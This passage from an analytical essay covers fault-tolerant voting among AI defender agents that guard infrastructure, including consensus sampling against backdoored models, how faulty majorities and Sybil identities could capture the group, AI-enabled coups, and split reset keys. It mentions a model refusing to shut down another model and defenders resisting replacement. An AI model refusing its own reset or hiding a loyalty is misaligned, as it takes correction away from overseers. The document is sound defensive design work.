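ZLB also assumes that the pool of replacements includes enough honest candidates to fill two-thirds of the seats, which would mean five of the seven defenders. The pool may contain many deceitful candidates, but it is finite, and nobody is admitted twice. In the worst case, the group admits every bad candidate once, catches it equivocating, and expels it, until only honest candidates are left. These assumptions fit AI defenders poorly. An attacker can easily produce new candidates, candidates that run the same model may share its flaw, and a bad defender may do serious damage before anyone can prove it faulty. Recovery also requires the attacker to keep control of the same members long enough for the group to find and replace them.

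Damage done before the recovery is a problem even in ZLB. In tests on up to 100 machines, with just under five-ninths of them deceitful, one type of attack could barely create a single conflicting decision under realistic network delays. Another created up to 165 when messages between groups of honest machines took five seconds. When delays were long, expelling the deceitful machines took 57 seconds and admitting their replacements took 21.

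A payment system can make up for such damage with money. Each ZLB member pays a deposit, which the system holds for a number of further blocks, w, and uses to repay the victims if the member cheats. If attackers can split the record into a branches and succeed with probability ρ at each block, the deposits D cover the expected losses when

(1 − ρ<sup>w+1</sup>) × D ≥ (a − 1) × ρ<sup>w+1</sup> × G

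G is the most that attackers can spend on one branch. With three branches and a 90% chance of success at each block, deposits worth a tenth of G are enough if the system holds them for 28 blocks.

No deposit can undo a patient's death or the release of an engineered virus, and an order to disconnect the hospitals can't be merged with an order to keep them connected, as two payments can. ZLB's confirmation step carries over best. In it, a member that has reached a decision waits to hear that others have reached the same one. To be sure that b liars have not led another honest member to a different decision, the member needs matching certificates, or sets of signed votes, from more than N − q + b members. With seven defenders, it needs certificates from six members to rule out a conflict caused by three liars, and from all seven to rule out one caused by four. A designer could require this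 confirmation before irreversible steps, such as wiping a utility's control computers. However, a single silent defender could block the seven-member version, and neither version would show that the decision was right.

### Release only what the safest models would have produced

Another approach accepts that most of the models may be bad and tries to limit what they can get through. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, are concerned with harmful outputs that no inspection can detect, such as an ordinary-looking picture that hides a secret message. Their method takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which ones those are. It works in rounds:

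1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Ask every model how likely it was to produce that same output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k.
4. If no output has passed after R rounds, give no answer.

Suppose three models write a program and s is 2. One of them is malicious and would write a version with a hidden flaw 30% of the time, while each of the others would write it once in a billion tries. The two lowest probabilities average one in a billion, and all three average about 10%, so the method accepts the flawed program about once in every hundred million times it comes up. If the models would write a different version 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the two averages are 15% and 20%, so the method accepts that version with probability 0.15/0.20, or 75%.

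In each round, the chance of releasing a given output is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, which equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. The total risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of unsafe, even when most of the models are malicious.

The method may give no answer. If a majority of the models are safe and their outputs overlap by an amount Δ, the chance of this is at most (1 − Δ/s)<sup>R</sup>, where s is the number of safe models and R is the number of rounds. For two safe models out of three with an overlap of 0.2, the limit is 0.9<sup>R</sup>, or 35% after ten rounds. Without a safe majority, there is no such limit. Two safe language models may also overlap very little, since they rarely produce the same long text. Kalai and colleagues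 note that the method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, where overlap just means agreement.

A vote on the hospitals is such a decision. Suppose there is no attack, each sound defender would order a disconnection 1% of the time, and each faulty one would always order it. With R = 3, the method gives these results:

| Safe defenders assumed (s) | Faulty defenders | Wrong order | Right answer | No answer |
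|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6% | 92% | 6% |
| 5 | 5 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 5 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

A designer who wants protection from a faulty majority has to accept that a faulty minority can stop the group from reaching the right answer. Setting s to 2 keeps wrong orders rare even when five of the seven defenders are faulty, but it also lets two faulty defenders block the right answer by giving it zero probability. More rounds would not help, because only the wrong answer can then get through.

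The guarantee is also only as good as the safest models. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) pointed out that if a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) has a 5% chance of working on a model, multiplying that risk by ten leaves a guarantee of little use. The method is better suited to harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as planting a hidden flaw in a program. It also helps against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. With seven models and s = 5, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of them. The method offers little protection against jailbreaks that work on many models at once.

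Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never released a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with one round, but answered all of them with four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

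*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method for failing to answer too often, and proposes a version that always answers. After R failed rounds, this version goes back to the outputs it rejected. It keeps those that came closest to passing and, among these, favors the one given the highest probability by the models most likely to produce it. Its safety guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the models are unsafe. With five faulty defenders out of seven and s = 2, it would order the wrongful disconnection about 98% of the time, compared with 3% for the original. Refusing to answer is therefore useful in a defense system, as long as someone has decided what happens after a refusal.

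### What an 85.7% fault rate meant

One study seems to show that a voting group can work with almost all of its members faulty. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, tested a method called CP-WBFT on groups of seven AI agents, six of which (85.7%) they labeled Byzantine. In the best version, the group reached the right answer to every question.

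CP-WBFT gives more weight to more confident agents. An agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents gave it. Each agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 in one version, while in the other a small trained program called a probe estimates it from the model's internal activity. In one example, six agents gave the wrong answer to a math problem with a confidence of 0.005, and the seventh gave the right one with 0.656, so the group chose the right answer.

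The six "Byzantine" agents in the study made honest errors and were not trying to deceive anyone. They ran a weaker model than the honest agent, such as GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini. In the tests with stated confidence, 70% of the first answers to the math questions were right when all seven agents could communicate with one another. At most 14% could have been right if six of the seven had been lying, so there was often no faulty majority.

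The version with the probe did face six wrong answers and one right one on each question. But there were only ten math questions and ten safety questions, which Zheng and colleagues had picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones didn't. The probe had also learned from examples with known answers, which nobody has for a new kind of attack on a water supply.

On the safety questions, stated confidence worked poorly. The group answered only three of the ten correctly when all agents could communicate, and two when they were connected in a tree. A real liar would do more damage by claiming a confidence of 1. Reading a model's internal activity is harder to fool, but a Byzantine defender that controls its own computer could send false readings. The result suggests that a group of honest but weak members can sometimes find its one strong member, but it offers no protection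 against a majority of liars.

### Prepare for a vote that can't be trusted

None of these methods removes the need for a fallback. The main options protect against different failures, and a faulty minority could abuse each of them:

| Fallback | What it protects against | What a faulty minority could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority veto | A wrong action approved by a faulty majority | Stop actions that the group needs |
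| Safe default state | Silence and conflicting orders | Force the default, then attack where it is weak |
| Check against outside facts | Wrong actions that a test can expose | Corrupt the data behind the test or overload it |
| Outside reset | Any faulty majority that someone notices | Provoke a reset during an attack |

**Minority veto.** Because an order needs five signatures, any three defenders can block it by refusing to sign. If five liars sign an order, the other two defenders need an explicit veto to stop it. But if any two defenders can veto an order, two liars can block everything. A one-member veto works even with six liars, but it also lets a single liar block everything.

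A veto is less dangerous if it only delays an order and sends it to people for review. Suppose a two-member veto lasts an hour and each defender may join two vetoes a month. B and D can then delay only two orders a month, by an hour each. But they would save those vetoes for a real attack, and an hour may be enough for malware to spread. So the designer should allow vetoes mainly on steps that are hard to reverse and can wait. A veto doesn't help when a faulty majority refuses to act.

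Lowering the threshold after such a refusal is risky. A threshold of four is safe only if none of the seven defenders is a liar, and the silent ones may be liars waiting for the group to lower it. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) describes lowering the threshold as a way to restart a blockchain whose members have stalled, and notes that waiting also works if the missing members have only crashed.

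Equipment can have a prearranged safe state that it returns to when it receives conflicting commands or no valid command for some time. It should do this automatically, without a vote. The right state depends on the area. Hospitals might stay connected with only their essential services running, the water supply might switch to manual control, and suspicious DNA orders might be put on hold.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) develops this idea for a blockchain. Its members stop confirming new records while an attacker holds a majority, and resume soon after honest members regain it. This works for a blockchain because the records confirmed before the pause stay valid, but a hospital network that does nothing during an attack may lose more machines every minute.

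Three liars can force the default at any time by staying silent, so the designer should assume that an attacker will choose when it happens. If the staff who take over need four hours to arrive, the default has to withstand an attack for at least four hours. Meanwhile, simple local protections should keep running, and each defender should still be able to cut off a few machines by itself. Where no single state is safe for that long, the area needs people on duty at all times.

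The airspeed on flight 888T was evidence from outside the vote, and a defense system can check its own votes against similar evidence. A technician can test the water by hand before a water company shuts down its pumps, and hospital staff can look at the machines that the defenders say are infected before the hospital disconnects.

The check has to be able to stop the order, and it must not depend on the same sensors as the order. If B and D supply the data for the water test, they can make it confirm their own false reports. They can also raise so many alarms that the technicians start approving orders without looking. If a check catches 90% of wrongful orders and each attempt is independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. An order that fails the check should therefore stop further orders of that kind until someone has found the reason.

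A passed check shows only that the order matches one fact. Checking orders also can't reveal an attack that the majority chooses to ignore, so someone would have to check even when there is no order. Technicians could, for example, test the water at random times and compare the results with what the defenders reported.

**Outside reset.** When voting can no longer repair the group, an authority independent of the vote has to replace some or all of the defenders. If faulty defenders have signed conflicting messages, their signatures show which ones to remove. *BlueBottle* (2025) gives this job to a separate group of guards, which watch the main group for conflicting decisions. In the worst case the design covers, three of six main members are faulty. The guards agree on proofs against at least two of them, and the main members then ignore those two. That leaves four members, three of them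 honest, which can decide by majority. The guards only need to check signatures, so they can be much simpler than the defenders, but most of the guards must be honest.

Without proof, nobody knows which defenders to replace. Suppose four of the seven are faulty, and the authority replaces three at random with sound ones. The chance that no more than two faulty ones remain is only 63%. If all the newcomers are sound, replacing any five is enough however many defenders are faulty, because only two of the old ones remain. If one newcomer might be faulty, the authority has to replace six.

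A full or nearly full reset therefore needs a second set of defenders, already tested and running models that don't share the first set's weaknesses. The new defenders shouldn't accept the old group's recent decisions just because they carry five signatures. They can start from the last record checked by someone outside the group and vote again on everything after it.

A faulty minority could try to provoke a reset just before an attack, so that the newcomers would face it knowing little about normal traffic. Three liars could do this by blocking every decision. The authority loses less by acting on such a false alarm if it has a spare group that has been watching all seven areas. It can also keep the equipment in its default state while replacing the defenders, so that the new group doesn't have to make urgent decisions in its first minutes.

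The people responsible should rehearse the reset regularly. They could begin with one area, have staff ready to take over by hand, and confirm that the equipment stops accepting commands from the old defenders. They should do this when no attack is under way and a failed step would do little harm. The crew of flight 888T tested a protection they assumed would work, and they were flying too low to recover when it didn't.

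## Keep control of the vote from becoming control of the defense

An authority that can reset the group can fill all seven seats with defenders that obey it. Those who keep the member list, nominate successors, count the votes or supply the models have similar power. Any of these parties could gain control of the defense even if every defender votes honestly and every signature is valid.

### Powers that outweigh a vote

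| Power | How its holder could take over within the rules |
|---|---|
| Keeping the member list | Record its allies' admissions at once and leave everyone else's waiting |
| Nominating successors | Offer only candidates it controls, so that the group must take one or leave the seat empty |
| Setting thresholds | Lower the threshold to the number of votes its allies have, or raise it until one ally can block everything |
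| Counting votes | Keep a vote open until its side has five votes, and close others at the first deadline |
| Choosing test cases | Test its opponents on the kinds of case they judge worst |
| Supplying models | Send several defenders a routine update that changes how they judge one kind of case |
| Running the hardware | Schedule maintenance so that its opponents are offline during an important vote |
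| Ordering an outside reset | Declare an emergency and replace the whole group with its own candidates |

Taking over the group by controlling nominations is slow but hard to notice. If the group replaces one defender a year and the nominating body offers only candidates it secretly controls, that body can block every decision after three years and make any decision by itself after five. The members can reject a candidate they distrust, but the group misses more attacks while the seat is empty.

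A body that chooses the test cases can get a sound defender expelled without faking any results. Suppose a defender gets 10% of ordinary cases wrong but 40% of one unusual kind. If the body picks only that kind, the defender's chance of failing six or more of 20 cases rises from about 1% to 87%. Several bodies should contribute cases to a common pool, and software should draw cases from it at random for all seven defenders.

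Technical designs often assume this problem won't arise. TOLERANCE, the system that replaces compromised machines, has a central controller that can drop and add members. Hammar and Stadler assume that attackers can't reach the controller and have no physical access to the machines. They suggest running the controller on software that keeps working when some of its machines crash, but not when they send false messages. These assumptions are reasonable for a company protecting its own servers from outsiders. In a defense for a whole society, they leave out the staff who configure the controller and the company that owns the building, and either could use false alerts to get a sound defender replaced. The limit of f compromised machines doesn't count the controller, although whoever runs it could replace every machine in the group.

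### Limit the seats that one supplier can hold

A supplier that provides five of the seven defenders holds a quorum, so it can order any action, expel the other two defenders and choose their replacements. A supplier with three defenders can't pass a decision alone, but it can block any decision, including one to remove its own models.

A cap of three seats, which can be enough against shared mistakes, is too loose for a supplier that may act in bad faith, because all of that supplier's defenders then count as Byzantine. If each supplier may hold up to c seats, and the group must survive s bad suppliers, then f = cs and the group needs at least 3cs + 1 defenders:

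| Bad suppliers to survive (s) | Seats per supplier (c) | Defenders | Votes needed | Suppliers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 9 | 7 |

To survive s bad suppliers, the group needs at least 3s + 1 suppliers, however many seats each one has. Giving every supplier a second seat adds watchers, but it doesn't help the group survive another bad supplier. With seven defenders and a cap of two seats per supplier, one bad supplier can use up the whole allowance for faults, so the group can't count on surviving an intrusion elsewhere at the same time.

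Caps may force the designer to accept weaker models, since there may not be seven suppliers with good enough systems. Caps by country are even harder to meet. A government can give orders to every supplier in its territory, so the same arithmetic requires at least four countries with no more than two seats each. A country would then have to give foreign AI systems access to its power grid. The American ban on Kaspersky shows that a government may reject foreign security software even on office computers.

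### One party under several names

A cap also gives a supplier a reason to enter under several names. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate members of a system to gain a large share of the votes or tasks. Douceur argued that without a central authority to check identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that large systems cannot meet in practice.

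He considered two ways to do without the authority. The first is to give every applicant a task that one party could not do twice at the same time, such as a hard computing puzzle with a short deadline. But a party with twenty times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can pass under twenty names. The group also has to test all the applicants at once, because if it tests them one after another, a single party can use the same computers for each test and enter under any number of names.

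The other way is for existing members to vouch for new ones. Douceur proves that if a newcomer needs q vouchers, any q faulty members can bring in as many false identities as they like. Fewer than q faulty members may be able to do the same if the group also admits applicants that pass a computing test. For example, if a newcomer needs five vouchers, two faulty members with enough computers for seven members can pass the test under at least five identities, then use those five to vouch for the rest.

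A large AI company has enough computing power to run seven defenders easily. It can also train several good models, so tests of judgment don't show that candidates have separate owners. If two candidates make the same unusual mistakes, an auditor has a reason to look for a connection, but a company could train its models differently to hide it.

The group therefore needs someone to find out who owns, trains and pays for each candidate, and whoever does this also gains power over membership. Douceur points out that a system may depend on an authority like this without its designers noticing. One file-storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organization that hands out addresses, and a planned change to the addressing system threatened the network's protection. A defense that accepts company registrations as proof of separate ownership would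 likewise depend on the offices that register companies. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later found no solution that works for every system. It gives online voting as an example where only a central authority had solved the problem.

### The Ronin theft

An attacker who breaks into one organization can also gain several seats without creating fake identities. Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity, and its bridge moves money between Ronin and Ethereum. In 2022 the bridge had nine validators. Fortune (2022) reported that any five of them could approve a withdrawal.

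Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers compromised an employee, got into the company's systems and took control of all four. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, an organization associated with the game. In November 2021, Axie DAO had given Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf, to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone inside Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain Axie DAO's signature.

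On March 23, 2022, the attackers approved two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the US dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the loss at $600 million. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The withdrawals were on Ethereum's public record the whole time, but the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

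Since only withdrawals needed approval, a threshold of five out of nine could withstand four dishonest validators. But Sky Mavis ran four, so a break-in at that one company gave the attacker four of the five approvals needed. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had chosen five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, so two unavailable validators can stop every withdrawal.

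Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to expand to 21, and eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if different parties control them. With 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a company running ten and able to sign for one more could again approve anything.

An auditor of the seven defenders should therefore count the seats that each party can reach by any route. Here is an invented example in which the suppliers respect a cap of two:

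| Layer | How the seats are grouped | Most seats in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | A, B / C, D / E, F / G | 2 |
| Supplier's country | A, B, G / C, D / E, F | 3 |
| Hosting company | A, C, D, F, G / B, E | 5 |

One government could block every decision by giving orders to two suppliers. One hosting company could sign any order if it could read the keys on its servers. Keeping the keys in hardware that never releases them would make that harder, though the company could still switch off five defenders. The auditor also has to look for old permissions like the one Axie DAO left in place. Permissions that expire unless both parties renew them would remove most of these.

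### Let each member choose whom to trust

The payment network Stellar has no common member list. *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (Kim, Kwon and Kim, 2019) describes how each validator picks a set of others that it trusts, called a quorum slice, and a threshold for how many of them must agree before it accepts a decision. A quorum is any group of validators that includes enough of each member's slice to meet that member's threshold.

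Nobody can take over such a network by editing a central list. Creating a thousand false identities also gives an attacker no influence unless somebody chooses to trust them. But the network is safe only if any two quorums still overlap after removing their faulty members, and no rule forces the participants to choose slices that ensure this. Among the seven defenders, A, B and C might trust only one another, while D, E, F and G trust only one another. The two groups could then issue opposite orders about the hospitals, even though nobody had lied.

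The researchers found a different weakness in practice. In January 2019, Stellar had 62 validators run by about 37 organizations, but every slice included at least one of the Stellar foundation's three validators. The researchers simulated the failure of two of those three. Eighteen others were already offline, so 20 validators were down. Another 28 then stopped because they could no longer get the approvals they needed, which stopped 12 more and then the last two. The failure of any two of the foundation's three validators had this effect.

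Two failures out of 44 active validators is about 4.5%. Kim, Kwon and Kim prove that no choice of slices can raise the tolerable share above a third, which a fixed list already achieves. *The security of the Coordicide* (2022) reports that, a few months later, many new validators joined Stellar in a short time, two validators crashed, and the whole network stopped. These findings describe Stellar in 2019, and its participants may have chosen different slices since.

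Stellar's participants concentrated their trust even though no rule required it. The network paid nothing for running a validator, so most of those who ran one had business with Stellar, and they tended to trust well-known organizations or their own partners. Hospitals and power companies choosing among defenders would probably do the same.

They might also be slow to drop a faulty defender. Over one month, 53 of Stellar's 62 validators never changed their slices. If every power station had to decide for itself to stop trusting D, many would still obey it weeks after the others had evidence against it.

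A designer can keep part of the benefit by combining a common list with a local condition. A hospital would accept a disconnection order only if it had five of the seven signatures and the approval of one more party that the hospital chooses. A captured group could not disconnect the hospital alone, and orders could not conflict more easily than before because each would still need five votes. The hospital would risk its chosen party being unavailable during an attack.

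### Who commands the defenders

A government or company might want to use the defending AIs for more than defense. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do those jobs, a few people may be able to command the systems without needing anyone else to cooperate. The systems might also have hidden loyalties because someone secretly trained them to serve one person or group.

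The seven defenders watch payments, telephones, electricity and transport. Five of them could cut off an opposition party's telephones and call it a response to malware. A ruler who appoints all seven could bring this about without any hidden loyalty, just by choosing defenders that follow the ruler's instructions about what counts as an attack.

Hidden loyalties are a threat even when the appointments are fair. A defender with a hidden loyalty could vote correctly for years and pass every ordinary test. A cap of two seats per supplier helps if a single supplier is responsible, because that supplier gets only two votes, but it helps less if an intelligence service has placed people at several suppliers.

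An auditor can look for favoritism by giving a defender the same evidence twice, changing only the names. If D votes to disconnect a network when it belongs to the opposition, but not when an identical one belongs to the government, D's vote depends partly on who owns the network. The auditor should repeat the test with the names of the suppliers, the nominating body and the holders of the reset. As with other tests, passing is weaker evidence of impartiality than failing is of favoritism.

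Designers could also train defenders to refuse clearly illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. But a defender allowed to refuse orders might also refuse a legitimate reset, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse tasks that would shut down another model. Designers can avoid part of this problem by letting defenders refuse to act against the public but giving them no way to prevent their own replacement.

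### Divide the work of changing members

An attacker would find it harder to replace an honest defender with a loyal one if different bodies accuse, remove and appoint defenders. The auditor or three defenders could open a case, five defenders could expel the member by vote, and a separate body could nominate the successor. An attacker who controlled only nominations would then have to wait for a seat to become free, and one who controlled only accusations could not choose who filled it.

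Dividing control among several bodies makes obstruction more likely. If each of three bodies independently has a 10% chance of falling under someone's control, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three do, but a 27% chance that at least one does. One may be enough to hold up a replacement. The chances are not independent if the same minister appoints the head of each body.

Delaying a change gives outsiders time to object. The designer can apply the delay mainly to appointments, since a dangerous defender may need to be removed right away. A one-week wait does little harm if a trained spare is already watching D's areas, but during an attack the group needs the spare's vote immediately. An emergency appointment could therefore take effect at once and expire after a week unless the nominating body and five defenders confirm it. The newcomer should not vote on its own confirmation.

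A public log lets anyone see who proposed each change and who signed it. The Ronin theft shows that a public record may go unread, so specific organizations should be required to check each entry and allowed to order a short pause. The log can also help attackers by showing, for example, that an AI monitoring the water supply has been removed. The group can hide such details until the handover is complete, as long as an outside inspector sees them immediately.

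Changing the rules should take more votes than acting under them. If the seven defenders need five votes to act and six to change a threshold, then to rewrite the rules, two liars have to mislead four honest defenders instead of three. The liars can also block any rule change by staying silent. That is acceptable while the current rules work, but it could prevent the group from correcting a bad rule.

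The higher threshold is also easy to get around if replacing a member still takes only five votes. Five allies can replace an opponent with a sixth ally and then change any rule they like. The designer could prevent this by counting only members that have held their seats for at least a year in votes on rules. The allies would then have to wait a year, during which outsiders could notice the swap and respond. After several recent replacements, though, too few members might qualify, and the group couldn't change its rules until more did.

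### Split the reset among several holders

The outside reset is for cases where most of the defenders are faulty, so the defenders cannot be the ones to approve it. Instead, several people or institutions can each hold a key, with a fixed number of keys needed to start the reset.

For a rough comparison, take five holders. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would join a wrongful reset and refuse a necessary one. Each also has a 10% chance of being honest but unreachable in a crisis. If the holders are independent, the number of keys required has these effects:

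| Keys needed out of five | Chance that corrupt holders can force a reset | Chance that a necessary reset fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Three keys give a reasonable balance under these assumptions. The holders might be a court, a committee of the legislature, an association of hospitals and utilities, a technical institute and a foreign partner. They should store their keys on separate systems, and none should be able to sign for another. If one company maintained all five systems, an attacker could get every key by breaking into it, much as the Ronin attackers got five signatures through Sky Mavis.

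The keys should also give their holders as little power as possible. If the holders can install any defenders they like, three corrupt holders can take over the whole defense. If they can only activate a spare group that other bodies have already chosen and tested, they decide when a reset happens but not who takes over. The reset could leave thresholds and seat limits unchanged, and the operators could keep the old defenders in storage so that a court could reverse a wrongful reset. This narrow reset fails if the spare group has the same fault as the first, so the holders also need to be able to run the equipment by hand.

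### Whether people should be able to overrule the group

The argument for leaving out the reset is that its holders are another guardian that could go wrong. They would control access to systems that a whole society depends on, so governments, criminals and the holders themselves would have strong reasons to misuse the reset. Splitting the keys among five holders offers little protection against a government that can arrest them all or replace them by law. A group of AIs that nobody can reset can't be captured this way.

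A defense that people cannot reset is beyond repair once its majority fails, because five faulty defenders can fill the remaining seats with allies and make their control permanent. Shared errors can make outside correction necessary even when no member is deceptive. People could repair the Holesky test network because they still controlled the computers. Leaving out the reset wouldn't remove human influence, since the people who supply the models and run the hardware would keep their powers.

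Whether the reset reduces total risk depends on how likely a faulty majority and a captured reset are, and how much harm each would do. With three keys out of five and the invented figures above, corrupt holders can force a reset 0.9% of the time, and the reset works in about 94% of the cases where it is needed. If both failures would do equal harm, the reset is worth having when the chance of a faulty majority is above about 0.9%. If a captured reset would do ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 9%. Nobody has measured either probability for a real group of defenders.

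The evidence on shared errors is a reason not to assume that a faulty majority is very rare, and limits on what the keys can do make capture less harmful. Both points favor starting with a narrow reset. A society that comes to trust its defenders can destroy the keys later, but if it starts without a reset and a majority of the defenders fails, it would have to add one while the defenders it needs to replace resist.
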